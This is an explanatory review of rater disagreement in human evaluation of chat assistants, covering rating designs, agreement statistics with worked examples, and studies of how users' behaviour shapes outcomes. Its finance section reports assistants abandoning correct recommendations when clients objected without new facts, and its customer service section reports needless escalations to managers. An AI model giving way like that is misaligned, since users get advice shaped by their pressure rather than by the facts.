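# Rater Variance in Human Evaluation of Chat Assistants: Why the Same Assistant on the Same Task Receives Different Scores

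## How people score chat assistants and how disagreement is measured

A chat assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that answers a person's messages in ordinary language, usually with a large language model. Developers test assistants partly with questions that have known answers and partly by asking people for their opinion. They need people's opinions when there is no answer key, as when judging whether a tutor explained a step clearly or whether a draft letter has the right tone. Developers use the resulting scores to choose between versions of an assistant and to train assistants through reward models, which learn to predict which reply a person would prefer. Researchers also treat human scores as correct (the "ground truth") when they check whether an automated judge works.

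People often disagree on these scores. Two users may give the same assistant an 8 and a 5 for help with the same task, and two readers may disagree over whether the same reply was good. These gaps can come from differences between the raters, the conversations they had, or their mood that day.

### Ways of collecting scores

Whatever a rater scores is called the item. It can be one reply, one pair of replies or one whole conversation.

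The most familiar way to score a chat assistant is to give it a number at the end of a conversation. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 real conversations between 107 crowdworkers and nine assistants for *SimulatorArena*, a study of whether simulated users could stand in for real ones. The workers asked for help with a mathematics problem or with a document such as an email or a blog post. Afterwards they rated the quality of the interaction from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent). Those who had written a document also rated it from 1 to 10, and anyone could give a single reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. One session could thus produce separate scores for the interaction, the document and individual replies, and a user who liked the finished email may still have disliked the process of writing it.

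Other studies ask people to choose between two assistants. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) let participants pick their own topic and sent every message they typed to two unnamed assistants side by side. After at least three turns, participants named a winner or declared a tie on five questions: task performance, communication style, how smoothly the exchange went, trust and safety, and the overall winner. The researchers used the same messages for both assistants because separate conversations drift apart. If one assistant answers in a line and the other writes a tutorial, the user's next question to each will differ, and the comparison is then between two different conversations. The drawback is that each follow-up has to suit both assistants' replies, unlike in ordinary use. Asking for a choice has the advantage that harsh and generous raters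 alike must judge one assistant against the other, but it doesn't show whether the winner was good or only less bad.

A rubric splits the judgement into several factors and describes what each point on the scale means. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to score 360 replies to invented mental health messages. The rubric had eight factors, including the severity of potential harm, empathy, and clarity about the limits of an AI system, each with five described levels. Every psychiatrist scored every reply (a crossed design). In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) used seven attributes and a 5-point scale for replies in the same field. With a rubric, researchers can see when two raters give similar scores overall but disagree about one factor, such as empathy.

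In any of these formats, the scorer can be the person who had the conversation (a participant rating) or someone who only read it (an outside rating). *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) collected both for the same dialogues. The users and three annotators who had not taken part answered the same questions, and the annotators were told to judge as if they were the users. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, relied on outside ratings of finished transcripts from assistants that make recommendations in dialogue.

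Outside ratings are common partly because participant ratings are scarce. Among the 70,450 customer support conversations in *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026), only 5.55% had a customer rating. Outside ratings also have a statistical advantage, because any number of outsiders can rate the same conversation, while each participant rates only their own. Two people who use the same assistant on the same task and rate their own conversations form a matched pair, but they have rated different items.

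### What goes into a score

One can write any single score as a sum:

score = overall mean + assistant + task + strictness + rater-specific preference + conversation difference + momentary inconsistency

Suppose two tenants in one building each ask the same assistant for help with a letter to the landlord about a broken boiler, and each scores the conversation from 1 to 10. The overall mean is the average score over all raters, assistants and tasks, perhaps 7. The assistant term is how much higher or lower people in general score this assistant than others. If it writes unusually clear letters, this term may be half a point. The task term is how much higher or lower assistants in general score on this task than on others. A letter about a boiler is easier to help with than a disputed tax bill, so every assistant tends to score higher on it.

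Strictness is a rater's general habit of scoring low or high. Some people give a good restaurant only three stars out of five, and they score assistants the same way. In the sum, this term is negative for a strict rater and positive for a lenient one. Rater-specific preference is a rater's liking for particular replies or assistants, beyond that general habit. If one tenant wants a short, blunt letter and the other wants a friendly one, a terse assistant gains a point with the first and loses a point with the second.

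The conversation difference arises because the tenants type different things. One mentions at the start that the landlord has already ignored two emails, and gets a firm letter that refers to them. The other leaves this out, gets a polite first request, and needs four more messages to correct it. Momentary inconsistency is the variation that remains when the same person judges the same item twice. For example, a tenant who gave the conversation an 8 in the evening rereads it the next morning and gives it a 7.

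Strictness moves all of a rater's scores up or down together, while preference changes their order. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on ratings by language models, separates the two effects in the same way. It uses generalizability theory, a statistical framework that divides the variation in scores among its sources. The measurement literature often calls strictness "severity". *Rating the Raters* (2026), for example, estimates a severity for each person who judged whether online comments were hateful and a difficulty for each survey question.

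The sum is a simplification. A rater who gives every answer a score between 6 and 8 is neither strict nor lenient, so a constant shift can't describe the habit, and it is counted in the preference term instead. The sum also ignores that an assistant may be good at writing letters and bad at algebra. This doesn't affect comparisons within a matched pair, because both people rate the same assistant on the same task.

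Now let the first tenant give an 8 and the second a 5. Subtracting one score from the other removes the overall mean, the assistant and the task, and leaves

3 = difference in strictness + difference in preference + difference between the conversations + difference in momentary inconsistency

That is one known number and four unknown ones. The second tenant may simply be three points stricter. Or the second tenant may have had a conversation that was five points worse and scored it two points more leniently. We cannot tell from two scores alone which term made them differ. Equal scores are also ambiguous, since a strict person with a good conversation and a lenient person with a poor one can both give a 7.

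More ratings can separate the terms only if they are the right kind. *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, by ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, sets out the usual analysis, in which a score is the sum of a mean, an item effect, a rater effect and an item-by-rater effect. A crossed design, in which every rater scores the same items, makes it possible to estimate the rater effect, which is strictness. If each rater scores each item only once, the item-by-rater effect combines preference with momentary inconsistency, and only repeat ratings can separate the two. If each rater scores just one item, strictness can't be separated from them either. The same is true of a matched pair, where the difference between the conversations is also mixed in.

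When several outsiders read the same conversations, differences between those conversations no longer cause disagreement between raters, because every rater has read both the good exchange and the bad one. The differences become part of what makes one item better than another.

### Agreement on categories

The simplest measure of agreement is percent agreement:

P_o = number of items on which the two raters gave the same score / number of items

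Percent agreement counts a 9 against an 8 as the same disagreement as a 9 against a 1. A more serious weakness is that it can be high simply because most scores are alike. Suppose two people each give a thumbs up to 95 of the same 100 replies, and each rejects five that the other approved. They agree on the 90 replies they both approved, so their agreement is 90%, but they never agree that a reply is bad. If each had handed out 95 thumbs up at random, they would be expected to agree slightly more often, on 90.5% of replies.

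Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language research, James (2026) gives the formula

kappa = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. In the thumbs example P_e is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05. Had the two people each approved of half the replies, with 45 shared approvals and 45 shared rejections, agreement would again be 90% but P_e would be 0.5 and kappa 0.8. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Plain kappa ignores the size of a disagreement, as percent agreement does. Weighted kappa, a variant for ordered scales, gives partial credit for near misses.

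Statisticians call high agreement with low kappa a paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* traces it to data in which raters place nearly everything in one category, either because the items are alike or because a rater habitually chooses that category. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a case where kappa is negative despite high agreement. Some researchers consider this a flaw in kappa and prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays close to percent agreement in such cases.

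A low kappa can still be informative, though. If 95% of replies get a thumbs up, the scores give very little evidence of whether raters can tell a good reply from a bad one, and a kappa near zero reflects that. It does not prove that the raters disagreed. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored how far assistants recognised a user's worsening delusions. A chance-corrected coefficient was negative for the four assistants whose scores hardly varied, even though the raters agreed most on those assistants. Percent agreement and kappa are therefore best read together, along with a count of how often raters used each score.

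Krippendorff's alpha, the coefficient in that study, starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average distance between scores that different raters gave to the same item. D_e is the average distance between any two scores in the whole data set, regardless of item. The researcher chooses how to measure distance. For categories it is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For numerical scales it is usually the squared difference, so a four-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which suits crowdsourced data. It estimates chance agreement from all raters' scores pooled together, whereas kappa uses each rater's scores separately. For two raters, alpha and kappa are often close but not necessarily equal.

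### Agreement on numerical scales

For scores from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, many researchers use an intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. Two of the versions suit a crossed design with raters who stand for a larger pool of possible raters:

ICC(2,1) = item variance / (item variance + strictness variance + remaining variance)

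ICC(2,k) = item variance / (item variance + (strictness variance + remaining variance) / k)

The remaining variance contains preference and momentary inconsistency. ICC(2,1) is the single-rater reliability: how far one person's score can be relied on. ICC(2,k) applies to the average of k raters and is normally higher, because averaging shrinks the part of the variation that comes from the raters. In both, strictness counts as disagreement. A third version, ICC(3,1), leaves it out:

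ICC(3,1) = item variance / (item variance + remaining variance)

ICC(2,1) measures absolute agreement, and ICC(3,1) measures consistency. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) explains the difference using two raters' scores, x and y. Absolute agreement is how closely y equals x, while consistency is how closely y equals x plus some constant. Many papers use the names ICC(A,1) and ICC(C,1) for the same two ICC formulas.

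Researchers estimate the variances from three mean squares. With n items and k raters, MSR is k times the variance of the items' averages, MSC is n times the variance of the raters' averages, and MSE measures what is left after removing both. The formulas, as Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, derive them for single ratings, are

ICC(2,1) = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1) × MSE + (k / n) × (MSC − MSE))

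ICC(3,1) = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (k − 1) × MSE)

and the version for averages is

ICC(2,k) = (MSR − MSE) / (MSR + (MSC − MSE) / n)

### Two raters and four replies

Rater A gives four replies 9, 8, 7 and 6. Rater B gives the same replies 7, 6, 5 and 4. They rank the replies in the same order with the same gaps between scores, but B is two points stricter on every reply.

The replies' averages are 8, 7, 6 and 5, with a variance of 1.67, so MSR is 2 × 1.67 = 3.33. The raters' averages are 7.5 and 5.5, with a variance of 2, so MSC is 4 × 2 = 8. Differences between replies and between raters account for all the variation in the scores, so MSE is 0. ICC(3,1) is therefore 3.33 / 3.33 = 1.0, while ICC(2,1) is 3.33 / (3.33 + 0.5 × 8) = 0.45. The other coefficients also vary widely on the same eight scores.

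| Coefficient | Value | What counts as disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% | Any two unequal scores |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.14 | Any two unequal scores, corrected for chance |
| Weighted kappa, squared distances | 0.38 | Gaps between scores, large ones more heavily, corrected for chance |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distances | 0.22 | Gaps between scores, against those in the pooled data |
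| ICC(3,1) | 1.00 | Differences in the order or spacing of items |
| ICC(2,1) | 0.45 | Strictness, and differences in order or spacing |
| ICC(2,k), two raters | 0.63 | The same, for the average of both raters |

The raters would seem to have nothing in common if we looked only at the first row, and interchangeable if we looked only at the fifth. Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating both the consistency and the absolute-agreement coefficients, because a wide gap between them indicates systematic differences between raters. Here the gap runs from 0.45 to 1.0, all of it due to differences in strictness.

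If B were three points stricter instead of two, the raters would still rank the items in the same order and ICC(3,1) would still be 1.0, but ICC(2,1) would fall to 0.27 and alpha to −0.13. A difference in strictness alone can therefore make alpha negative when the gap between the raters is large compared with the gaps between the items, so a negative alpha does not prove that raters rank items in opposite directions.

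Verbal labels for these numbers add little. Koo and Li would call an ICC of 0.45 poor because it is below 0.5, but the scale that Jafari and colleagues use would make it fair because it is above 0.40. Koo and Li write that no standard values for acceptable reliability exist. They also warn that a low ICC may result from items that vary little, much as kappa falls when nearly every reply gets a thumbs up. They advise using at least 30 varied items and three raters. The four replies used here to show the arithmetic are far too few to estimate anyone's reliability.

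### Matching the coefficient to the use

The right coefficient depends on how the scores will be used. If a company releases an assistant only when its replies reach 7, the level of the scores matters, so ICC(2,1) is suitable. In the example, rater A would pass three of the four replies and rater B only one. If the same raters score every assistant and the company wants to know which is best, B's strictness lowers all the scores equally, and ICC(3,1) is enough. Badawi and colleagues report both kinds when they compare automated judges with clinicians, because a judge can rank replies as the clinicians do and still score them all too generously. If decisions use the average of several raters, ICC(2,k) replaces ICC(2,1). Kappa or alpha suits thumbs, safety labels and choices between two replies, and alpha handles missing ratings better.

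Differences in strictness can be ignored only when the same raters score every assistant. If rater B is two points stricter than rater A, and each scores a different assistant of equal quality, B's assistant will appear two points worse. ten Hove and colleagues show that the error strictness adds to a comparison grows in proportion to how little the sets of raters overlap, from none when the same people score everything to its full amount when no two items share a rater. They also object to a common reading of ICC(3,1), under which the raters in a study are the only ones of interest. They argue that this is seldom true, and that a researcher can want consistency and still wish to generalise to other raters.

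In a matched pair, two people use the same assistant on the same task, and each scores only their own conversation. This design cannot separate absolute agreement from consistency. The only intraclass correlation (ICC) available is the one-way version, ICC(1,1), which treats any difference between the two scores as error.

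## How far two users differ on the same assistant and the same task

Published studies rarely include pairs of users who rated the same assistant on the same task. Dou and colleagues obtained 220 such pairs for SimulatorArena. The two users gave different scores in most pairs, and in over 40% of pairs their scores were more than one point apart on a 10-point scale. However, two scores drawn at random from the same set of mostly high ratings would also differ most of the time.

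### How the pairs arose

The 107 workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Sixty-six worked on maths and 75 on documents, so 34 did both. The researchers admitted only experienced workers with an approval rate of at least 98%, paid them about $20 an hour, and discarded low-quality submissions. They also barred about 6% of workers from further tasks for low-quality work. These measures make careless clicking a less likely explanation for the disagreement, but don't rule it out.

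For maths, each worker chose one of 1,000 problems from levels 3 to 5 of MATH, a standard problem collection. For documents, each chose to write an email or letter, a blog post or a piece of creative writing, on a listed topic or one of their own. Each worker then got one of nine assistants at random. Two workers formed a matched pair if they happened to choose the same problem or topic and get the same assistant. There were 186 pairs for documents and 34 for maths, where workers had far more problems to choose from.

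The conversations lasted more than 20 minutes on average, with about seven or eight turns. The 1 to 10 scale had a written description for every two scores. A 5 or 6 meant average help that might contain errors and brought only partial progress. A 7 or 8 meant good, useful support, and a 9 or 10 meant clear, comprehensive and insightful guidance. Two users whose scores differed by more than one point had therefore always chosen different descriptions.

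### The pair results

| What the users rated | Pairs | Same score | One point apart | More than one point apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction, document tasks | 186 | 21.5% | 36.6% | 41.9% |
| Finished document | 186 | 25.8% | 31.7% | 42.5% |
| Interaction, maths tasks | 34 | 14.7% | 29.4% | 55.9% |

For documents, 78.5% of pairs rated the interaction differently and 74.2% rated the finished document differently. For maths, 85.3% rated the interaction differently. The maths users also submitted a final answer, and in 12 of the 34 pairs (35.3%) only one user got it right.

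These percentages imply that the average gap between two users is at least 1.2 points for each of the two document ratings and 1.4 points for maths. These minimums assume that every pair in the last column was exactly two points apart, so the true averages are higher if any pairs were three or more points apart.

The maths pairs seem to disagree more than the document pairs, but 34 maths pairs are too few to be sure. A 95% interval for the share of maths pairs more than one point apart runs from about 39% to 71%, which includes the 41.9% for document pairs.

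### Gaps between users and gaps between assistants

Whether a gap of 1.2 points is large depends on how much the assistants' ratings differ. The table gives each assistant's mean ratings and, for maths, the share of users who reached the right answer. The maths columns exclude single-turn conversations, in which the tutor gave away the solution at once, leaving 427 of the 450 conversations.

| Assistant | Interaction, documents | Finished document | Interaction, maths | Right answers, maths |
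|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.82 | 8.37 | 8.18 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.67 | 8.20 | 6.70 | 50% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.63 | 8.41 | 7.56 | 64% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.53 | 8.53 | 7.98 | 65% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 8.49 | 8.24 | 7.20 | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.47 | 8.45 | 8.20 | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 8.45 | 8.29 | 8.41 | 78% |
| Phi-3 small | 7.45 | 7.63 | 5.61 | 61% |
| Phi-3 medium | 5.92 | 6.14 | 5.67 | 79% |

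On document tasks, mean interaction ratings for the seven assistants other than the two Phi-3 models ranged from 8.45 to 8.82, a span of 0.37 points. The average difference between two users' ratings of the same assistant on the same topic was at least three times that span.

One user's opinion of each assistant is weak evidence of which is better, as a made-up example shows. Suppose users of assistant A give scores of 7, 8, 9 and 10 with probabilities 0.10, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.25, and users of assistant B give them with probabilities 0.20, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.15. A's mean is 8.75 and B's is 8.40, so they are about as far apart as the highest and lowest of the seven. If we ask one user of each, A's user gives the higher score 46.5% of the time, B's user does about 27% of the time, and they tie about 27% of the time.

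The means are much steadier than single scores because each averages 51 conversations. The large pair gaps do not prove that the seven assistants were equally good. A weak assistant was still detectable despite these gaps, as Phi-3 medium's mean was more than 2.5 points below that of each of the seven.

In maths, the assistants' mean interaction ratings ranged from 5.61 to 8.41, a span of 2.8 points, so a single user's score is more informative there, at least for telling a poor tutor from a good one. It is a less reliable sign of whether the user reached the right answer. Phi-3 medium had the second-lowest interaction rating but the highest share of right answers, although that share comes from only 33 conversations.

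### How often two users would differ by chance

The figure of 78.5% needs a baseline, because two people can easily give different scores on a 10-point scale. Take assistant A's distribution again, with scores of 7, 8, 9 and 10 at probabilities 0.10, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.25. The probability that two random draws match is

0.10² + 0.30² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.285

so they differ 71.5% of the time. They are more than one point apart if they are 7 and 9, 7 and 10, or 8 and 10, which happens 27% of the time.

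The observed 78.5% is only seven percentage points above this baseline. Most of the disagreement is therefore what we would expect from any two people who mostly give scores from 7 to 10, even if they had used different assistants for different tasks. The share of pairs more than one point apart, 41.9%, is well above 27%. The likelier reason is that the real scores were more spread out than those in the example, particularly for the Phi-3 models, not that matched users disagree more than strangers do.

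The baseline changes a good deal if we allow for lower scores. If scores from 5 to 10 have probabilities 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, their mean is 8.15, almost the same as the 8.16 that the nine assistants averaged for interaction on document tasks. Two random draws then differ 80% of the time and are more than one point apart 46% of the time, both slightly more often than the matched pairs.

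Both distributions are invented, so we can't use them to determine exactly how much the matched users agreed beyond chance. A better baseline would be the agreement between workers who had different assistants or topics, calculated from their actual scores. Krippendorff's alpha is based on a similar comparison, and other researchers could calculate it because Dou and colleagues released their data. The percentages alone don't rule out that the assistant and topic had very little influence on a user's score.

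For the maths answers the comparison comes out differently. In the 427 conversations, 66% of users reached the right answer. If two users each succeed 66% of the time, independently of each other, exactly one of them succeeds in

2 × 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.449

or about 45% of pairs. The observed share was 35.3%, so users with the same tutor and problem ended up with the same result somewhat more often than this baseline predicts. As a chance-corrected agreement, that is 1 − 0.353 / 0.449, or about 0.21.

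Some agreement of this kind is expected because problems differ in difficulty. If users solved half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half 42% of the time, the average would still be 66%, but only 33% of pairs would split, even if the two users' results on each problem were independent. The sample is also small. Of 34 pairs, 12 split, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 21% to 52%. That interval includes the 45% expected by chance, so the data can't establish that the pairs agreed more often than chance would predict.

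### Why the pairs don't reveal the cause

Dou and colleagues take the pair results as a sign that users' experiences with the same assistant vary widely. They may well be right, but matched pairs can't show whether the conversations differed or only the users' standards. The researchers standardised each worker's scores before comparing them with those of simulated users, which removes some of the difference in strictness between workers. But the pair percentages are based on point differences on the original scale, so they don't include this correction.

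"The same task" is also a looser description for documents than for maths. Before the writing began, GPT-4o offered each worker ten questions about what the document should contain. Workers could add or remove questions but had to answer at least six. Two people who chose the same topic could therefore have wanted quite different documents, one easy to write and the other hard. In maths, both users faced the same problem with one right answer, yet they disagreed about the interaction at least as often as users did for documents. This suggests that freedom over the document isn't the whole explanation, but there were too few maths pairs to be sure.

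Self-selection could instead have made the gaps smaller than random assignment of tasks would have. The workers in a pair had picked the same topic, so they may have been more alike than two people chosen at random.

The pairs also share raters. Only 75 workers make up the 186 document pairs, so each worker appears in about five pairs on average. For example, three people who choose the same topic and draw the same assistant form three pairs. A single very strict worker could therefore create several of the large gaps. An ordinary 95% interval for the 78.5% would run from about 72% to 84%, but this is too narrow because it treats the pairs as independent.

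Finally, all nine assistants date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may make fewer of the mistakes that spoil one user's conversation but not another's, which would bring scores closer together. But users may still disagree about tone or length as much as before. We can't tell from the 2024 pairs which of these is the case.

### Later studies with several users per task

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) have since collected data that could answer some of these questions, in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They asked 451 people to play customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer service assistants for airlines and shops. Three people did each task, all with GPT-5.2, and each rated their own conversation. The ratings included an overall score from 1 to 5 and questions about efficiency, smoothness and whether they would use the assistant again. Three users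 per task make three pairs, so the study contains up to 495 matched pairs, more than twice as many as SimulatorArena. The instructions also fixed each customer's goal, which left less room for two users to interpret the same task differently.

Zhou and colleagues do not report how far the users in these pairs differed. They compare three batches of participants and report a human agreement score of 97.4 out of 100 for the ratings, which corresponds to an average difference of 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. One point on a five-point question is 0.25 on that scale, so if the score compared individual users, at most about one pair in ten could have differed at all. A difference this small is plausible for batch averages, in which high and low ratings cancel out. The researchers write that having three people per task allows aggregate comparisons but reveals little about agreement on any one task.

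Pair gaps calculated from this study may also understate how much users differ, because its quality control could have removed honest but unusual ratings. GPT-5 checked whether participants had played their role properly and whether their survey answers fitted the conversation, and the researchers kept only the conversations that passed. In a trial on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that one of the researchers had accepted.

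Two other studies have many users per task but measured task success instead of asking for ratings. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave people in four countries four shopping tasks each from a pool of 18, always with GPT-4o as the assistant, which produced roughly 75 conversations per task. GPT-4o had failed three of the tasks in all five trial runs with a simulated customer, but participants in the United States succeeded in 30.8% of their attempts at them. If the three tasks were equally hard, two of these participants chosen at random would have had different outcomes on the same task about 43% of the time. The researchers also attributed 62.2% of the failures in 45 failed conversations with human users to the user and 24.5% to the assistant.

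*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) had people answer multiple-choice questions with the help of GPT-4o or the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. It collected 7,336 conversations on 396 questions, or about nine for each question and model. On questions that GPT-4o alone answered correctly in all 50 attempts, users still ended more than 300 conversations with a wrong answer. The accuracy gap between the two models was 25 percentage points when they answered alone, but less than 10 when people worked with them.

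Both studies confirm on a larger scale that the same assistant can help one user succeed at a task while another fails. They can't show how far apart those users' ratings would be, because a user's satisfaction often doesn't match their success. In the customer service study, τ-bench's automatic check marked some conversations as failures, and participants judged 70.6% of those successful.

Ordinary use is unlikely to supply the missing pairs of users who gave the same assistant the same task, since people bring their own tasks. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses 351 real sessions in which people built web apps, games and other projects with an assistant. The sessions came from 348 users, and the researchers report no such pairs among them.

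## Different users have different conversations with the same assistant

Two people who bring the same task to the same assistant can receive help of different quality, so their scores can differ even if they apply the same standard. The SimulatorArena pairs can't show how often this happens, but studies that control more of the conversation or measure its outcome give some idea.

### How two conversations drift apart

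A language model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, so an early difference in what two users write affects every later reply. For example, two people may each have a sudden, severe headache, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. One writes that it came on within seconds and is the worst they have ever had. The other asks whether stress can cause headaches, and the assistant will probably answer about stress.

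Real users often leave out information in this way. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked members of the public to consult an assistant about invented medical scenarios, then read 30 of the transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the assistant asked. One user seems to have held back details on purpose to test the assistant's suggestions.

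Users also answer the assistant's questions differently. If it asks about a stiff neck, one person checks and says yes, while the other ignores the question and asks which painkiller to take. A user who insists that it is only a migraine may get a firmer warning or talk the assistant out of its advice. Finally, people stop at different points, so someone who leaves after the first reply never sees a warning that would have come in the third.

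By the end, one person may be scoring advice to go to hospital and the other advice to rest.

### The same message can get different replies

The same message can also get different replies on different runs, because assistants usually generate text partly at random. Bean and colleagues found two users who described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages. The assistant told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The messages weren't identical, so small differences in wording may have contributed.

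Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 shopping tasks to cover a range of difficulty. On 12 of them, the same assistant with the same simulated customer had succeeded in some of five trial runs and failed in others. Yet across three runs of the full set of 115 shopping tasks, the success rate had a standard deviation of only 1.2 percentage points. An assistant's average can therefore be steady even when each user's result depends partly on chance.

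The conversation difference in a matched pair therefore has two parts:

conversation difference = effect of what the users wrote + random variation in the assistant's replies

Researchers can't separate differences between users from random variation with only one conversation per user. They need either repeated runs or an average over many tasks, in which the random variation largely cancels out.

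### An experiment that changes only the user

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest controlled test of the user's effect. It covers 20 assistants on 806 tasks in six domains, with language models playing the users. Each simulated user had a private card describing a person's knowledge, habits and needs, except for a neutral user that served as a reference.

In every domain except maths, the researchers sent the assistant the task's opening question, saved its reply, and had every simulated user continue from there, so the conversations were identical until the user's second message. The facts of the task were the same for everyone, and the assistant never saw the card, so it could learn about the user only from the messages. Any consistent difference between the conversations must therefore have started with what the user wrote. A separate grader, rather than the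 simulated users, scored every conversation against the same task criteria, so users' strictness couldn't affect the results.

Real users already differ in their first messages, as the medical transcripts show, but the shared opening removes that difference. In maths, each simulated student wrote their own opening and got a separate first reply, so the comparison there includes the opening.

| Domain | Tasks | Types of user, besides neutral | Gap between highest- and lowest-scoring type, mean of 20 assistants |
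|---|---|---|---|
| Health consultation | 200 | 5 | 7.0 points |
| Coding | 100 | 6 | 8.1 points |
| Maths tutoring | 205 | 6 | 1.6 points |
| Financial advice | 97 | 6, plus 5 written for each question | 3.1 points |
| Customer service | 132 | 8 | 9.0 points |
| Travel planning | 72 | 5 | Not included in this comparison |

All scores run from 0 to 100, but they measure different things, so the gaps can't be compared directly between domains. The researchers chose the coding and finance tasks partly because earlier runs had shown differences between users, and chose the customer service cases and users in a similar way. The gaps in these three domains are therefore likely to be larger than on a random sample of tasks. The health results involved no such selection, so they are better evidence of a typical gap.

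In finance, the highest- and lowest-scoring types of user were 24 points apart on a typical selected question with one assistant and 22 with another, while repeated runs with the same type of user differed by about 5. Comparing these figures exaggerates the user's effect, because with twelve types of user, the highest and lowest scores would be far apart even if the type made no difference. If random variation of this size were bell-shaped, we would expect a gap of about 14 points by chance. However, the researchers kept only questions on which the differences recurred in further rounds and passed a statistical test, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

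### Health: what the user volunteers

In the health tasks, the assistant played a doctor. Each case had about 13 criteria, such as asking about a symptom or establishing part of the patient's history, and the assistant's score was the share of them that the consultation covered. One type of user knew medical terms, was patient and trusting, and volunteered details. Another was a novice in a hurry who worried about privacy and offered little unless asked.

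All 20 assistants scored higher with the informed user. The average gap on matched cases was 7.1 points (95% interval 6.4 to 7.8), or roughly one criterion per case. The gap reached 11.58 points for GPT-6 Sol. It was somewhat larger for Claude Opus 5.5, but the models that simulated or graded that assistant's consultations differed between the two types of user.

The most likely reason is that more of the patient's facts came out in conversations with the informed user, by 15.9 percentage points on average. In one case with Claude Opus 5.5, this user volunteered examination findings, blood tests and a scan that the novice never mentioned, and coverage was 90%, compared with 55% for the novice. Part of the gap comes directly from the scoring, because information that a user volunteers can meet a criterion without the assistant having to ask.

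Users may not notice when a consultation is worse. In another case, GPT-6 Sol covered 69% of the criteria with the informed user and 27% with the novice, but it fully met both users' requests. The novice had asked for a focus on next steps and got it. A real patient in the novice's position might give a high score without knowing which questions the assistant had left out.

### Customer service: staying too long or leaving too soon

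In customer service, the assistant had a written policy and tools for looking up and changing orders. It completed a case only if it carried out the required checks before making the right decision and ended the case as the policy prescribed. Of the same 132 cases, GPT-6 Astra completed 125 (94.70%) with customers who doubted their own memory, but only 95 (71.97%) with customers who asked for the reason behind a decision.

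This contrast is the most extreme the researchers found in customer service, so it isn't typical. The 14 assistants whose transcripts they could analyse in full, which don't include Astra, had average completion rates of 73.2% and 65.1%. Half of them did significantly worse with customers who wanted reasons than with the neutral customer.

The type of customer had little effect on whether these assistants made the right decision, but it often changed how the conversation ended. After the assistant had approved their request, some customers asked why the problem had occurred, and many assistants then handed the case to a manager, although the policy gave no reason to do so. This happened in 31.2% of approved cases with customers who wanted reasons, compared with 3.8% with the neutral customer. Where the policy required the assistant to refuse and then involve a manager, customers who gave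 up early left after the refusal, and completion fell from 71.6% to 47.7%.

An assistant can also complete a case without giving the customer what they want. Self-doubting customers had the highest completion rate across the 20 assistants but the lowest score for meeting their needs, 37 out of 100. They wanted the assistant to check a fact against the record, and it could often finish the case without doing that.

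### Finance and coding: when users push back

The finance tasks show the effect of pushing back particularly clearly because every client received the same first reply. Deng and colleagues compared longer conversations with a neutral client's conversation that stopped after that reply, and counted how often the assistant had lost credit for its recommendation by the end of the longer one. Assistants lost 14.9% of this credit with clients who questioned the advice and 5.9% with the other standard types of client. All 18 assistants in the main comparison lost more with the clients who questioned the advice.

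On one question about protecting against falling prices, 17 assistants first gave the preferred answer in the experts' scoring guide. Sixteen of them withdrew it after a client objected without offering new facts. The advice they gave instead may not always have been wrong, but a client who accepted the first reply would have received different advice.

Users who push back can also get better help. In two coding conversations with Fable 5.1, the same type of user followed up in different ways. One asked for the code to be reorganised, which introduced an error. The other challenged the assistant's argument, which exposed an error and led to a working program. Whether a demanding user improves the result depends on what they ask for and how the assistant responds.

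### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

The main objection to these results is that a language model simulating a user may exaggerate what is on its card or miss differences that matter among people. Deng and colleagues checked whether the simulated users followed their cards, kept to the facts and stopped for reasons that fitted the conversation. In the five domains with a pass-or-fail check, the average pass rate was 95.70%. In finance and maths, leaving out the conversations that failed barely changed the assistants' task scores, so invented facts or users who abandoned their role are unlikely to have caused the gaps in those two domains.

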